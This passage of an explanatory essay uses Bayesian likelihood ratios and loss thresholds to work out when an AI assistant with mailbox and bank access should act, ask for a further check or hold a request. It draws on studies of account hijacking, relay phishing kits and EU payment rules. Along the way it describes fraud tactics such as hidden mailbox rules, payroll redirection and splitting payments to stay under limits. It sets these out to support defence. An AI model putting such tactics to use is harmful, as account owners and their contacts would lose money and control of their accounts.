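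Google's columns count giving up as a failure. Dividing the owners' pass rate by the attackers' shows how strongly a pass points to the owner. The owner is about 20 times as likely as a bulk phisher to enter a correct texted code, but only 3.4 times as likely as a targeted attacker. For a prompt on the phone, the figures are 76 and 7.6. Prompts may do better partly because they show the owner what kind of device is trying to log in and where it is, which a texted code does not.

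Targeted attacks are rare. Google's *New research* (2019) estimated that the hackers for hire it studied, who charged about $750 to break into an account, targeted one user in a million. But that fee would be well worth paying to break into an account at a firm whose assistant can send €50,000.

Failing a check is weaker evidence than passing one, because owners fail too. In one Google experiment, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when the site asked for it. Among the two-factor users in the table, 24% failed the prompt, compared with 99% of bulk phishers, so a failure raises the odds of an impostor only about fourfold. Among users Google challenged because they were on a new device and a new network, 62% failed the prompt, so a failure raises the odds only about 1.6 times.

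Microsoft's study also compares whole populations of business accounts. Over five months in 2022, impostors got into an estimated 1.0071% of accounts without a second proof and 0.0079% of those with one, a reduction of 99.22%. Some of the difference may be because organisations that require a second proof are more careful in other ways. Even so, the assumed base rate of impostors should be much lower for accounts with a second proof.

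These figures come from 2018 and 2022, and phishing has changed since then. With the relay kits described in the first section, the thief gets the owner to complete the second check. When the owner does so, the thief is about as likely as the owner to pass, so the likelihood ratio of a correct code is close to 1.

Relay attacks are now common. Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) describes a relay kit that appeared in August 2023 and was eventually used to send tens of millions of phishing messages to more than 500,000 organisations each month. The security software company Elastic reports that, at its peak, the kit accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked. Microsoft and Europol led an operation against it in March 2026. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that daily volume dropped to a quarter of its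 earlier level for two days and later recovered. That April, attackers in a separate relay campaign targeted 35,000 users in 13,000 organisations within three days, according to Daily Security Review's *Microsoft*.

None of these sources reports how many recipients gave up a working code, so they can't replace the 4% in the table. But they suggest that phishers get through a login more often now than in 2018.

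Passkeys and security keys resist relaying because the browser ties each answer to the address of the site that requested it, so an answer given on a fake page doesn't work on the real one. An app that generates codes lacks this protection because it can't detect which site the owner is looking at. Google reported in 2019 that no user who relied *exclusively* on security keys fell for targeted phishing during its study. If an account also accepts texted codes, a thief can bypass the key. A passkey login is therefore the strongest evidence in common use that the owner was present, as long as the account has no weaker login method.

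### As the session ages

Even a passkey shows only who was present when the session began. After that, a valid session token rules out people who don't have it, but it barely helps distinguish the owner from a thief with a copy (the likelihood ratio is about 1). The details recorded at login don't help either, because they still describe the owner's laptop and city when the request comes from a thief on another continent.

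The chance that someone has copied the token grows over time. Suppose malware copies the tokens of 1 session in 100,000 each day. After 30 days, a thief holds the token in about 3 sessions out of 10,000. If the thief makes half the requests in those sessions, about 1.5 requests in 10,000 come from someone who never logged in, which is more than the 1 in 10,000 assumed for the login itself.

A session that has lasted a month without a complaint is less likely to have been started by someone with a stolen password, because many such impostors are soon thrown out. Among 5,000 hijacked accounts that Google returned to their owners, half were returned within 13 hours. But a thief who quietly uses a copied token may go unnoticed, and the older the session, the weaker the evidence its login gives about who is making requests now.

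Device-bound sessions are meant to make copied tokens useless. In Google's version, described in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026), the computer's security chip creates a secret key at sign-in that nobody can export. The site issues only short-lived cookies, and to get each new one the browser must prove that it still has the key. A thief who copies a cookie can use it only until it expires. Google says session theft has fallen significantly where it uses the system, but gives no figure. *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (Google, 2026) announced in May that the system was now on by default for business customers using Chrome on Windows, and that people with personal Google accounts could use it too.

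With a device-bound session, an agent has good reason to think that requests still come from the machine that logged in, but that machine may not be the owner's. The key is created at sign-in, so a thief who signs in with a stolen password gets a session bound to the thief's computer. Google is working on a way to bind sessions to a key the device already holds. Malware that stays on the owner's computer could send requests from there without copying anything. Other sites have to add support for device-bound sessions before the sessions protect their users.

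### An unfamiliar device

The firm with the AI assistant logged in with a password and a code from the phone, and the assumed impostor rate of 1 in 10,000 already accounts for both. Suppose the agent can also see that the login came from a device the firm has never used, and that this multiplies the odds of an impostor by 20. The odds were 1 to 9,999 and are now 20 to 9,999, or about 1 to 500, which is a probability of about 0.2%.

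An unfamiliar device would raise the odds of an impostor by a factor of 20 if, for example, 60% of impostors' logins and 3% of owners' logins came from unfamiliar devices. A familiar device would then multiply the odds by 0.40 / 0.97, or 0.41, which is a much smaller change, and the probability of an impostor would fall to about 1 in 24,000. The familiar device may even be the impostor's, because Google's system in Doerfler and colleagues' study stopped challenging phishers once they had got into an account.

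LinkedIn's data shows how uncertain such a factor is. Freeman and colleagues found that 96.3% of legitimate logins came from a country in the user's history, as did 1.0% of the botnet's attempts and 93.3% of logins to accounts that impostors had taken over. A new country therefore had a likelihood ratio of 27 (99.0 / 3.7) for the botnet, but only 1.8 (6.7 / 3.7) for the impostors who got in. LinkedIn's defences already checked the country, so few impostors logging in from a new one got past them. An agent learns much less from a sign that the login system has already acted on.

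Not every login system acts on a new device. For *Is This Really You?* (2020), Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth created accounts at eight large services and logged in to them repeatedly from Cologne. Facebook, Steam, Twitch and iCloud asked for no further proof when only the network address changed, even to one in Oregon. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (Makowski and Pöhn, 2023) found that changes to the browser and device settings rarely triggered a check at Google, Amazon or Facebook. After one such change, Amazon asked for the password again and added a puzzle to keep out bots, but a thief with the password could pass both.

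The factor of 20 therefore applies to a service that lets new devices in without an extra check. If the service had texted an extra code to confirm the new device, and the requester had entered it correctly, the ratio for a bulk phisher would be 0.04 / 0.82, or about 0.05. Multiplying that by 20 gives about 1, so the odds would end up roughly where they started. A targeted attacker passes the check more often, so the odds would end up about six times higher than they started. For a thief using a relay, the full factor of 20 would still apply. In the running example, the service asked for nothing extra, so the odds stay at about 1 to 500.

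## What the request itself reveals

Based on the login alone, the odds of an impostor at the firm are about 1 to 500 when the device is unfamiliar. The request can change those odds, because owners mostly read and answer their mail, while impostors usually want something to steal. The odds of an impostor are therefore higher for some requests, especially those that move money, give lasting control of the account or hide what is happening in it.

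The request has its own likelihood ratio, which is the share of impostors' sessions that include it divided by the share of owners' sessions that do. Studies of hijacked accounts give rough figures for impostors. Figures for owners matter just as much but are much harder to find.

### What hijackers do after logging in

The best data on impostors' behaviour still comes from Google's 2014 study of manual hijacking. Bursztein and colleagues examined 575 accounts that hijackers had broken into in November 2012. The hijackers spent three minutes on average working out what an account was worth, mostly by searching the mail, and left if it didn't seem valuable. If it did, they spent another 15 to 20 minutes trying to make money from it, most often by asking the owner's contacts for an emergency loan.

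In a separate experiment, Google recorded what hijackers searched for. The most common term was "wire transfer", at 14.4%, followed by "bank" at 11.9%, while "password" made up only 0.6%. The study doesn't give the number of searches, so it is hard to know how precise these figures are.

A search for "wire transfer" is strong evidence only if the owner rarely searches for that phrase. The ratio is 144 if the phrase appears in 1 in 1,000 of a student's searches, but less than 3 if it appears in 1 in 20 of a bookkeeper's.

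Some hijackers also changed the account's settings. In the November 2012 sample, hijackers had created a forwarding rule in 15% of accounts and altered the reply address in 26%, which sends contacts' answers to a mailbox the hijacker owns. They had changed the recovery details, such as the backup email address or phone number, in 21% of accounts, compared with 60% in a sample of 600 accounts from October 2011.

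It isn't clear what the 60% and 21% are percentages of. Just before giving them, the study reports how often hijackers who changed the password also deleted the owner's mail. It may likewise count changes to the recovery details only in those cases. According to Bursztein and colleagues' slides, hijackers changed the password in 15% of cases in 2012. If the 21% refers only to those, hijackers changed the recovery details in about 3% of all hijacked accounts. The slides list the two figures side by side with no restriction, which slightly favours reading the 21% as a share of all hijacked accounts.

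Google also chose the 575 accounts from those whose owners had asked for help recovering them. As at Telenor, quiet intrusions were less likely to be noticed, so the sample probably overstates how often impostors change settings.

Onaolapo, Mariconti and Stringhini (2016), in *What Happens After You Are Pwnd*, avoided that problem by using decoys. They created 100 Gmail accounts for employees of an invented company, filled them with genuine business mail under changed names, and leaked the passwords on public websites, in criminal forums and through malware. Over seven months they recorded 326 accesses. In 224 of these, the intruder logged in and did nothing else. Intruders looked for valuable information in 82 accesses and changed the password in 36. They sent mail from eight accounts. Some intruders did more than one of these.

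An agent would get no request from the 224 intruders who only logged in. Some of them may have realised that the accounts were fake, since no new mail was arriving. Of the 102 accesses in which the intruder did something, 80% involved searching for valuable information and 35% involved changing the password. Intruders who got their passwords through malware never changed them, so the owner of a real account could still have logged in.

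### Payroll and new devices

More recent reports describe similar aims. The security company Proofpoint found that about 10% of the Microsoft 365 accounts it saw compromised in the last quarter of 2025 had a malicious mailbox rule, an automatic instruction to delete, move or forward certain messages. Proofpoint's *Mailbox rules in O365* reports that the fastest was created about five seconds after the takeover. Such a rule keeps working after the owner changes the password. The 10% is close to Google's 15%, although Google counted only forwarding rules.

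A payroll thief who takes over an account can redirect money, keep control of the account and hide the changes. Microsoft describes a group that broke into the accounts of US university employees in 2025. The intruders created a rule that deleted alerts from Workday, the payroll service. They registered their own phone numbers for two-factor authentication, then changed the bank accounts that received the employees' salaries.

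Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) reports that other intruders, who had obtained passwords by phone, also registered their own authentication devices, as Scattered Spider's callers did. In at least one of these break-ins, the intruders also deleted the email notifying the owner of the new security method, according to Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters flip the script on MFA in new data theft attacks*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) lists the sudden appearance of new authentication devices on privileged accounts as a warning sign.

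None of these reports gives the share of takeovers in which the intruder registers a device, or how often owners register one themselves, as many do when they buy a new phone. The reports show that the ratio for such a request is probably well above 1, but not whether it is 5 or 500.

### The three requests

The firm's assistant learns almost nothing about who is asking from the first of its three requests, which is for a summary of the week's mail. A hijacker would find the summary useful for judging what the account is worth, but owners ask for summaries constantly. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the odds are the same as they were after the login.

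If we use Google's 21% as the share of impostors' sessions that include a change of recovery address, and assume that 0.1% of owners' sessions include one, the change is 0.21 / 0.001 = 210 times as common in impostors' sessions. At the assumed rate of 1 impostor in 10,000 logins, a request for this change raises the odds that the user is an impostor to 0.021, a probability of about 2%. If the login also came from an unfamiliar device, which multiplied the odds by 20, they rise to 0.42, a probability of about 30%.

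Of every ten such requests from unfamiliar devices, about three would be an impostor's and seven the owner's.

If impostors' sessions are 50 times as likely as owners' sessions to include a payment to a new payee (for example, 25% versus 0.5%), the odds that the requester is an impostor become 0.005, or 0.1 with the unfamiliar device.

| Request | Likelihood ratio | Odds (probability) of an impostor | The same, from an unfamiliar device |
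|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the week's mail | About 1 | 0.0001 (0.01%) | 0.002 (0.2%) |
| New recovery address | 210 | 0.021 (2%) | 0.42 (30%) |
| €50,000 to a new payee | 50 | 0.005 (0.5%) | 0.1 (9%) |

The change of recovery address is stronger evidence of an impostor than the payment, although the payment looks more alarming. Firms exist partly to pay people, and they often pay someone for the first time. Verafin's *A Deep Dive Into Wire Fraud and Business Email Compromise* reports that 23% of wire transfers in its data went to payees new to the customer. (Verafin sells fraud detection to banks and argues that they flag too many of these payments.)

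That 23% limits how much the new payee can contribute to the ratio of 50. Even if every impostor's transfer went to a new payee, this detail would multiply the odds by only 1 / 0.23, or about 4.3. The remaining factor of about 11.5 has to come from impostors requesting transfers more often than owners do, which fits if owners request one in about 2% of sessions. But if the firm uses its assistant mainly to pay suppliers and requests a transfer in half its sessions, about 11.5% of its sessions include a transfer to a new payee, and the ratio falls from 50 to about 2.

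The estimate that owners change their recovery address in 0.1% of sessions is just as uncertain. It fits someone who logs in 500 times a year and changes the address every two years. Someone who logs in four times a year and changes it every five years does so in 5% of sessions, which gives a ratio of about 4. For the firm, whose twelve people make about 6,000 logins a year, 0.1% means six changes a year, which is reasonable if each person has their own mailbox. If they share one mailbox and its recovery address changes every two years, the ratio is twelve times higher, at about 2,500.

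The figure for impostors is also uncertain, because Google counted hijacked accounts, not sessions. Using the 21% directly assumes that a hijacker logs in once. If a hijacker logs in ten times and changes the address in just one session, the share per session is 2.1% and the ratio is 21. Reading Google's percentage more narrowly, as 3% of accounts, would give a ratio of about 32. The 30% in the table could therefore be several times too high, or too low for a firm that almost never changes the address.

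### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying the ratio for the device by the ratio for the request assumes that owners make the same requests on unfamiliar devices as on familiar ones, which is probably false. For example, an owner logging in from a new phone may update their recovery details while setting it up. Suppose that owners change the recovery address in 1% of sessions on unfamiliar devices, ten times the overall rate. The ratio for the request is then 21 instead of 210, the odds of an impostor are 0.042 instead of 0.42, and the probability is about 4% instead of 30%.

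Evidence from two requests can overlap in the same way, because people who change one security setting often change another. Suppose that 20% of impostors' sessions and 0.2% of owners' sessions include registering a new phone for login codes, a ratio of 100. If 60% of impostors who change the recovery address also register a phone, compared with half of owners who do, then registering a phone after changing the address has a ratio of only 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. With a ratio of 210 for the address change, the combined ratio is 210 × 1.2, or about 250. Treating the requests as independent would give 210 × 100 = 21,000, enough to make an impostor more likely than not even on a familiar device.

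A second suspicious request should count only for the evidence it adds to the first, as with a new country and a new network address. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often owners and impostors make particular combinations of requests to AI assistants. A provider with enough confirmed takeovers in its records could estimate these figures. Without such figures, an agent that adds up several warning signs will probably be overconfident.

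### Owners in an emergency

Account owners make their most unusual requests when something has gone wrong. A bookkeeper whose phone and laptop have been stolen on a business trip may borrow a computer, log in from a foreign hotel, replace the recovery address and urgently need to pay someone, so almost every detail of the session resembles an account takeover.

An explanation doesn't help much, because impostors can give one too. The hijackers in Google's study wrote to the owner's contacts claiming that muggers had attacked them abroad and taken their phone. The story made the request for money seem reasonable and discouraged the contacts from calling to check. If the bookkeeper tells the assistant about the theft, the assistant learns little unless it can confirm part of the story elsewhere.

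Owners who have just discovered a takeover are even harder to tell from impostors. Microsoft advises them to reset the password, end all active sessions, and remove or re-register their authentication devices. An impostor may do the same things to lock the owner out. If owners changed their recovery address in 10% of sessions in the days after a warning from their provider, the ratio for that request would fall from 210 to 2.1. The warning would also raise the starting odds of an impostor, since it is a sign that somebody has broken in. But an agent that kept using 210 would mistake many owners for impostors as they tried to secure their accounts.

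### When impostors adapt

Impostors change their behaviour when it stops working. Between its two samples, Google began letting owners restore mail and settings that a hijacker had deleted or altered. Among hijackers who changed the password, the share who also deleted the owner's mail fell from 46% to 1.6%. Changes to the recovery details fell from 60% to 21% over the same thirteen months. If owners still changed their recovery details in 0.1% of sessions, the ratio of the hijackers' rate to the owners' rate fell from 600 to 210.

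Between 2011 and 2012, hijackers moved from locking owners out to hiding from them. Bursztein and colleagues' slides show password changes falling from 54% to 15%, while forwarding rules rose to 15% and altered reply addresses to 26%. The slides give the 2011 figure for both of these as zero with a question mark. An agent that had learned to recognize takeovers from the 2011 cases would have missed many of those in 2012.

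Impostors can avoid some signs more easily than others. Proofpoint found that 16% of malicious mailbox rules were named with a single full stop, a clue that is useful only until attackers choose better names. Location can also be fairly easy to imitate. When Onaolapo and colleagues posted passwords on public websites and said the owners lived in the American Midwest, intruders connected from a median of 939 kilometres from that area, compared with 7,900 kilometres when the posts gave no location.

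A thief who wants the firm's money has to move it, so payments to new payees should remain informative for longer than the name of a mailbox rule. But the thief may only need the assistant to send an email that persuades somebody else to pay.

### Harmless steps

Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755* describes a payroll fraud in Canada in which intruders used stolen session tokens and renewed them at about five in the morning, when the account's owner was unlikely to be working. They searched the company's internal pages for words such as "payroll" and "finance". They created a rule that moved messages containing "direct deposit" or "bank" to a folder the owner was unlikely to open, then wrote to the human resources department with the subject line "Question about direct deposit". In one case the department replied with instructions for changing the bank details, which the intruders followed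 to send the employee's pay to their own account.

An assistant could have received nearly all of this as ordinary requests. Employees look up payroll contacts, file their bank mail in folders and ask how to change where their salary goes. The pattern becomes suspicious when the same person hides replies about bank details and then asks a question that will prompt them.

Multiplying the ratios for the separate steps can underestimate a pattern like this. Suppose owners create a rule to hide bank mail in 0.1% of sessions and ask about changing their bank details in 0.1%, while impostors do each in 10%. Each request has a ratio of 100, so multiplying them gives 10,000, which raises the probability of an impostor from 1 in 10,000 to about 50%. But if the same impostors do both, the pair appears in 10% of impostor sessions. If owners do the two for unrelated reasons, the pair appears in only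 one in a million of their sessions. The true ratio is then 100,000, and the probability is about 91%.

Multiplying the evidence from separate requests can overstate or understate the total, depending on who tends to make those requests together. Owners often add a new phone and new recovery details at the same time, but they have little reason to ask a question and also set up a rule that hides the answer.

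An agent can recognise the pattern only if it can see all the steps. In the university payroll frauds, the evidence was split between the email system and Workday, and Microsoft says that only comparing the two revealed the fraud. The firm's assistant is well placed to make such a comparison because it works in both the mailbox and the bank account. But an impostor could spread the steps over several days, and an assistant with no record of earlier sessions would see only one harmless-looking request each time.

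A longer record may mix an attacker's actions with the owner's, since both may use the account on the same days. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020) tried to separate the two by comparing each login with the locations and browsers the owner normally used. The paper warns that its rules don't catch every attack and that a determined attacker could evade them. An agent that judges a week of requests together could blame the owner for a mailbox rule the attacker created, or treat the attacker's payment as normal because the owner had spent the week paying suppliers.

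## How sure an agent should be before it acts

At the firm with the AI assistant, a request to pay €50,000 to a new payee has about a 0.5% chance of coming from an impostor if the device is familiar, and about a 9% chance if it isn't. Whether the assistant should pay depends on that chance and on how much the firm would lose if the assistant paid an impostor or turned the owner away.

### Higher stakes, same odds

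The more harm a request could do, the smaller the chance of an impostor an agent should tolerate. But greater potential harm doesn't by itself make an impostor more likely. Suppose the firm can send the €50,000 by a method the bank can reverse for a week or by one it can't reverse, and that owners and impostors choose between the two in the same proportions. The chance that an impostor is asking is then the same for both methods, but a mistake costs much more with the irreversible one.

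Impostors make more than their share of harmful requests, but the likelihood ratio of 50 for the payment already reflects that, so the agent shouldn't use the size of the sum to raise the odds of an impostor again.

Philosophers have argued about stakes and evidence since at least 1953, when Richard Rudner published *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

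Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to people who know how much harm a mistake would do. An agent that first estimates the odds and then compares them with a threshold follows Jeffrey's division of labour. But Rudner had already argued that stating a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is. His point is fair in the running example, where somebody had to decide that 1 in 10,000 was a good enough starting figure. A bank should put more work into measuring that figure than a photo-sharing site should.

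A later dispute is about whether the stakes affect what a person knows. In *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), Jason Stanley discusses a woman called Hannah who wants to pay in a cheque and remembers that the bank was open on a recent Saturday. Stanley holds that if nothing depends on it, she knows the bank will be open this Saturday, but if she has a large bill to cover by Monday, she doesn't know, although her memory is just as good. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath reached a similar conclusion, in a 2002 article and a later book, from the principle that people are entitled to act on what they know. On that principle, an assistant that isn't entitled to pay without a further check doesn't know that the owner is asking.

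Their opponents hold that knowledge depends on things like truth and evidence, whatever the stakes, and many of them reject the principle. In Jessica Brown's well-known counterexample from 2008, a surgeon who saw the patient that morning checks the notes again before removing a kidney. A nurse explains that the surgeon knows which kidney it is, but should check anyway because a mistake would be so terrible. The traditional view also avoids the awkward result that two assistants with identical evidence could differ in what they know only because one firm has more money in the bank. In the principle's favor, it does sound odd to tell a customer "I know it's you, but I won't pay in case it isn't."

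On either view, the surgeon should read the notes and Hannah should find out the opening hours. The two sides disagree about when to use the word "know". An agent can avoid the word by comparing how likely an impostor is with how bad each mistake would be.

### Acting, checking or refusing

An agent that receives a request can act on it, refuse it, or ask for a *step-up check*, a further proof of identity before that particular action. Four quantities determine which is best:

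- *L* is the loss from serving an impostor.
- *B* is the loss from refusing the owner.
- *c* is what a check costs the owner, mostly in time.
- *d* is the share of impostors that the check stops.

Let *p* be the probability that the requester is an impostor, and let *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*) be the odds. Acting causes a loss of *L* if the requester is an impostor and nothing otherwise, so its average loss is *pL*. Refusing causes a loss of *B* if the requester is the owner, so its average loss is (1 − *p*)*B*. Checking causes the owner a loss of *c*, and impostors who get past the check still cause the full loss *L*. Dividing all three averages by (1 − *p*) expresses them in terms of the odds.

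| Choice | Average loss | Average loss ÷ (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | pL | oL |
| Refuse | (1 − p)B | B |
| Check | (1 − p)c + p(1 − d)L | c + o(1 − d)L |

Comparing the entries in the last column two at a time gives the thresholds:

**acting beats refusing when o < B / L**

**checking beats acting when o > c / (dL)**

**checking beats refusing when o < (B − c) / ((1 − d)L)**

The *action threshold* is the odds above which the agent should no longer simply do as asked. It is c / (dL) if a worthwhile check is available and B / L if not. A check is worthwhile at some odds only if c is less than dB. Otherwise, refusing is better than checking at any odds high enough to make checking better than simply doing as asked.

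The possible loss, L, is in the denominator of every threshold, so doubling it halves the odds of an impostor that the agent should tolerate, but doesn't change the probability that the person asking is an impostor.

### Decisions on the three requests

All the figures in this example are assumptions. A check costs the owner €0.50, about a minute of paid time, and stops 90% of impostors. Giving an impostor a mail summary costs €20. Letting an impostor change the recovery address costs €2,000, for the work of regaining the mailbox and the damage done in the meantime, while refusing the owner this change costs €50. For the payment, L is the full €50,000, and refusing the owner costs €200 in late fees and annoyance.

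"Hold" in the table means refusing for now, until the firm confirms the request by a route that the impostor is unlikely to control.

| Request | Check above | Hold above | Familiar device | Unfamiliar device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the week's mail | 0.028 | Not reached | 0.0001: act | 0.002: act |
| New recovery address | 0.00028 | 0.25 | 0.021: check | 0.42: hold |
| €50,000 to a new payee | 0.000011 | 0.04 | 0.005: check | 0.1: hold |

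If the payment request comes from a familiar device, paying at once would cost an average of €250 for every such request the owner makes, because the odds of a €50,000 loss are 0.005. Checking first would cost €25.50, and refusing would cost €200. If the request comes from an unfamiliar device, paying at once would cost €5,000, checking about €500, and refusing still €200.

A request to change the recovery address is a stronger sign of an impostor than the payment request, but the assistant should be stricter about the payment. At odds of 0.1, it should hold the payment but only ask for a check before changing the address.

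If no check were available in the familiar-device cases, for instance because the firm's phone was switched off, the assistant should refuse the payment, since 0.005 is just above B / L = 0.004. It should still change the address, since 0.021 is just below 0.025.

"Act if the requester is probably the owner" would be a much worse rule. Freeman and colleagues start from a version of it, which labels a login an attack when the odds of an attack exceed 1. This minimizes the number of mistakes but treats turning away an owner as just as bad as admitting a thief, so they let the threshold move. An assistant that followed the unadjusted rule would send the €50,000 when the request came from an unfamiliar device, despite a 9% chance that the requester was an impostor.

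### When the odds are wrong

Since the assumed 1 in 10,000 could be ten times too high or too low, this table gives the decisions for three starting rates.

| Request and device | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail summary, either device | Act | Act | Act |
| Recovery address, familiar | Check | Check | Check |
| Recovery address, unfamiliar | Check | Hold | Hold |
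| Payment, familiar | Check | Check | Hold |
| Payment, unfamiliar | Check | Hold | Hold |

Three answers change, but only between checking and holding. The assistant should not change the address or send the money without a check in any of these cases.

When a check is easy and effective, the agent doesn't need accurate odds, which partly answers the objection that a threshold is useless because nobody has measured them. For the payment, checking is the best choice at any odds between 0.000011 and 0.04, so the upper limit is about 3,600 times the lower. For the recovery address, it is about 890 times the lower. This ratio equals d(B − c) / ((1 − d)c), which doesn't contain L, so the size of the loss doesn't affect it.

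When the exact odds matter, the agent should average the probabilities it considers plausible. If the base rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, the average is about 1 in 2,000. That is five times the 1 in 10,000 in the middle of the table, so uncertainty about the rate is a reason for some extra caution. The odds for the payment from a familiar device would rise to 0.025, and the agent should still check.

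The quality of the check matters as much as the starting odds. If the check stopped 99% of impostors instead of 90%, the assistant should run it in both of the 1 in 10,000 cases where it would otherwise hold the payment. If the check stopped only 20%, which is possible when phishers relay codes in real time, the assistant should hold the payment even when the request comes from a familiar device.

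The formulas also assume that owners always pass, but 24% of Google's two-factor users failed the prompt on their phone. If a share *f* of owners fail and each failure costs B, checking costs the owner c + fB on average. The action threshold is then (c + fB) / (dL). At f = 0.24, it rises from 0.000011 to 0.0011 for the payment and from 0.00028 to 0.0069 for the recovery address.

The decisions at 1 in 10,000 stay the same. But at 1 in 100,000, the assistant should now take both actions from a familiar device without a check, including sending the €50,000. This result is uncomfortable, but it assumes that each failed check costs the firm the full €200, though an owner who fails one check can usually try another.

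### Whose losses, and how large

L should include the whole loss, no matter who bears it. If a hijacker has the assistant ask the firm's contacts for an emergency loan, the firm might lose little, but the contacts could lose thousands. An assistant that counted only the firm's money would set L near zero and send the messages. The next section covers who eventually pays, which is a matter of law.

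NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* requires US federal agencies to count harm to outsiders when they decide how much proof an online service needs. One of its examples is a service that controls a water treatment plant. Everyone who drinks the water could be harmed, and most of them will never log in.

Counting harm to outsiders can change the answer for the mail summary, because the firm's mail contains its customers' details. At odds of 0.0001, the assistant should start checking when L exceeds about €5,600. From an unfamiliar device, where the odds are 0.002, it should start at about €280. A clinic whose mail contains patients' test results should probably require a check when the device is unfamiliar, and perhaps at the lower odds too.

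An agent that treated the loss from a disaster as infinite would refuse nearly every request. If L were infinite, every threshold would be zero, and no login brings the odds of an impostor down to zero. Almost any request, even one for a mail summary, could lead to disaster by some route. Refusing an owner can also be disastrous, since somebody who has just discovered an intruder may need the assistant to shut down a server within minutes.

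Most losses have a limit. A payment can't exceed the account's balance and credit, or the bank's daily cap. Losing €50,000 might still close a small firm, which would make the harm greater than the sum lost. If the firm considers that outcome three times as bad as losing the money alone, L becomes €150,000 and the assistant should hold the payment above odds of 0.013 instead of 0.04. It should still ask for a check at 0.005.

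An agent can sometimes reduce L by choosing a step that it can undo. If asked to delete a cloud server, it can switch the server off and keep the disk for 30 days. Delaying a payment has a similar effect. Suppose the assistant tells everyone at the firm about the €50,000 payment and waits a day, which costs €20 and lets somebody catch 70% of the impostors who got past the first check. If the request comes from a familiar device, the check and the delay together cost an average of €28, slightly more than the €25.50 for the check alone. If it comes from an unfamiliar device, they cost about €170, compared with €200 for refusing, so the assistant could go ahead after both.

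### The EU's limits for payments

European payment law already has thresholds of this kind. Banks must normally apply *strong customer authentication*, which means checking at least two of something the customer knows, something they have and something they are. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a bank skip this for an online payment if the bank's fraud rate for that type of payment is at or below a limit, the amount is at or below the cap tied to that limit, and real-time monitoring finds nothing suspicious, such as an unusual device or location.

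The annex to the regulation sets the largest payment allowed at each fraud rate. Multiplying that amount by the fraud rate gives a rough expected loss per payment.

| Largest payment | Fraud limit, cards | Expected loss, cards | Fraud limit, transfers | Expected loss, transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 | 0.015% | €0.015 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 | 0.01% | €0.025 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 | 0.005% | €0.025 |

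Under the threshold formula, an agent should start checking when oL exceeds c / d, so the loss it tolerates should be the same at every amount. The limits for transfers come close to that, at 1.5 to 2.5 cents. The limits for cards vary by a factor of three and are strictest for the largest payments.

All six losses are well below the 56 cents that the assumed values of c and d imply for the firm. If d is 0.9, the €250 and €500 limits for transfers imply a value of about two cents per check for the customer's time and trouble. That seems low, unless the rule is also meant to prevent harm beyond the stolen sum.

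These expected losses are approximate. The regulation defines the fraud rate as the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type, including those for which the bank required strong authentication. The rate for payments without strong authentication could be higher, because the payer gave no extra proof of identity, or lower, because those payments passed the monitoring.

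A bank can use this exemption only if it measures its fraud rate every quarter and has auditors review the figures. If the rate goes over the limit, the bank must tell its regulator at once. If the rate is over the limit for two consecutive quarters, the bank must stop using the exemption for payments in that range until the rate has been back within the limit for one quarter. By the same standard, a company offering an AI assistant would have to measure how many of its users are impostors before letting the assistant skip checks.

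The three requests have rough counterparts in these rules. A customer can usually see the account balance and the last 90 days of payments without strong authentication, except on the first visit or more than 180 days after the last strong authentication. A €50,000 payment is far over the €500 cap, so a low fraud rate can't exempt it. The bank can skip strong authentication if the payee is on the customer's list of trusted payees, but adding someone to that list requires it. Companies that use dedicated payment systems can have a separate exemption.

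The EU is replacing the law behind these rules. In April, the Council of the EU (2026) issued the compromise text of a new Payment Services Regulation, which expressly requires strong authentication when a customer changes a password or contact details online. That would cover the banking equivalent of adding a new recovery address. Exemptions must depend on criteria such as the risk of fraud, the amount and whether the payer is a consumer. The European Banking Authority has a year after the law enters into force to draft the detailed conditions, including how to calculate fraud rates.

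Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, with the European Parliament's second reading, signature and publication still to come. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox.

### Splitting a large request into small ones

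A threshold that depends on the amount gives an impostor a reason to ask for smaller payments. At odds of 0.005, the firm's assistant should pay up to about €111 to a new payee without a check, because 0.005 × 0.9 × €111 is €0.50. An impostor could take €50,000 in about 450 payments of that size.

The remedy is to count everything since the last check as one loss. A second €111 payment to a new payee then brings the total to €222, which is over the limit. The 2018 regulation has a similar rule for small online payments. A bank can allow a payment of up to €30 without strong authentication if the earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than €100, or if there have been no more than five of them. Depending on which limit the bank applies, an impostor can take at most €130 or €180 before it asks for proof. Contactless cards have similar limits of €50 per payment and either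 €150 in total or five payments.

A running total in euros works less well for an assistant that can do many different things, because a harmless-looking step, such as creating a mail rule, adds nothing to it. The assistant would have to estimate what the steps make possible together.

### Levels of proof

NIST also ties the amount of proof to the possible harm, but uses three levels. For each group of users, an agency judges whether an intruder could do low, moderate or high harm, based on what that group can do in its online service. The result sets the starting level for three things: how carefully the agency checks who a person is when an account is opened, how strong the login is, and how well protected the message is that one service sends another to confirm who a user is.

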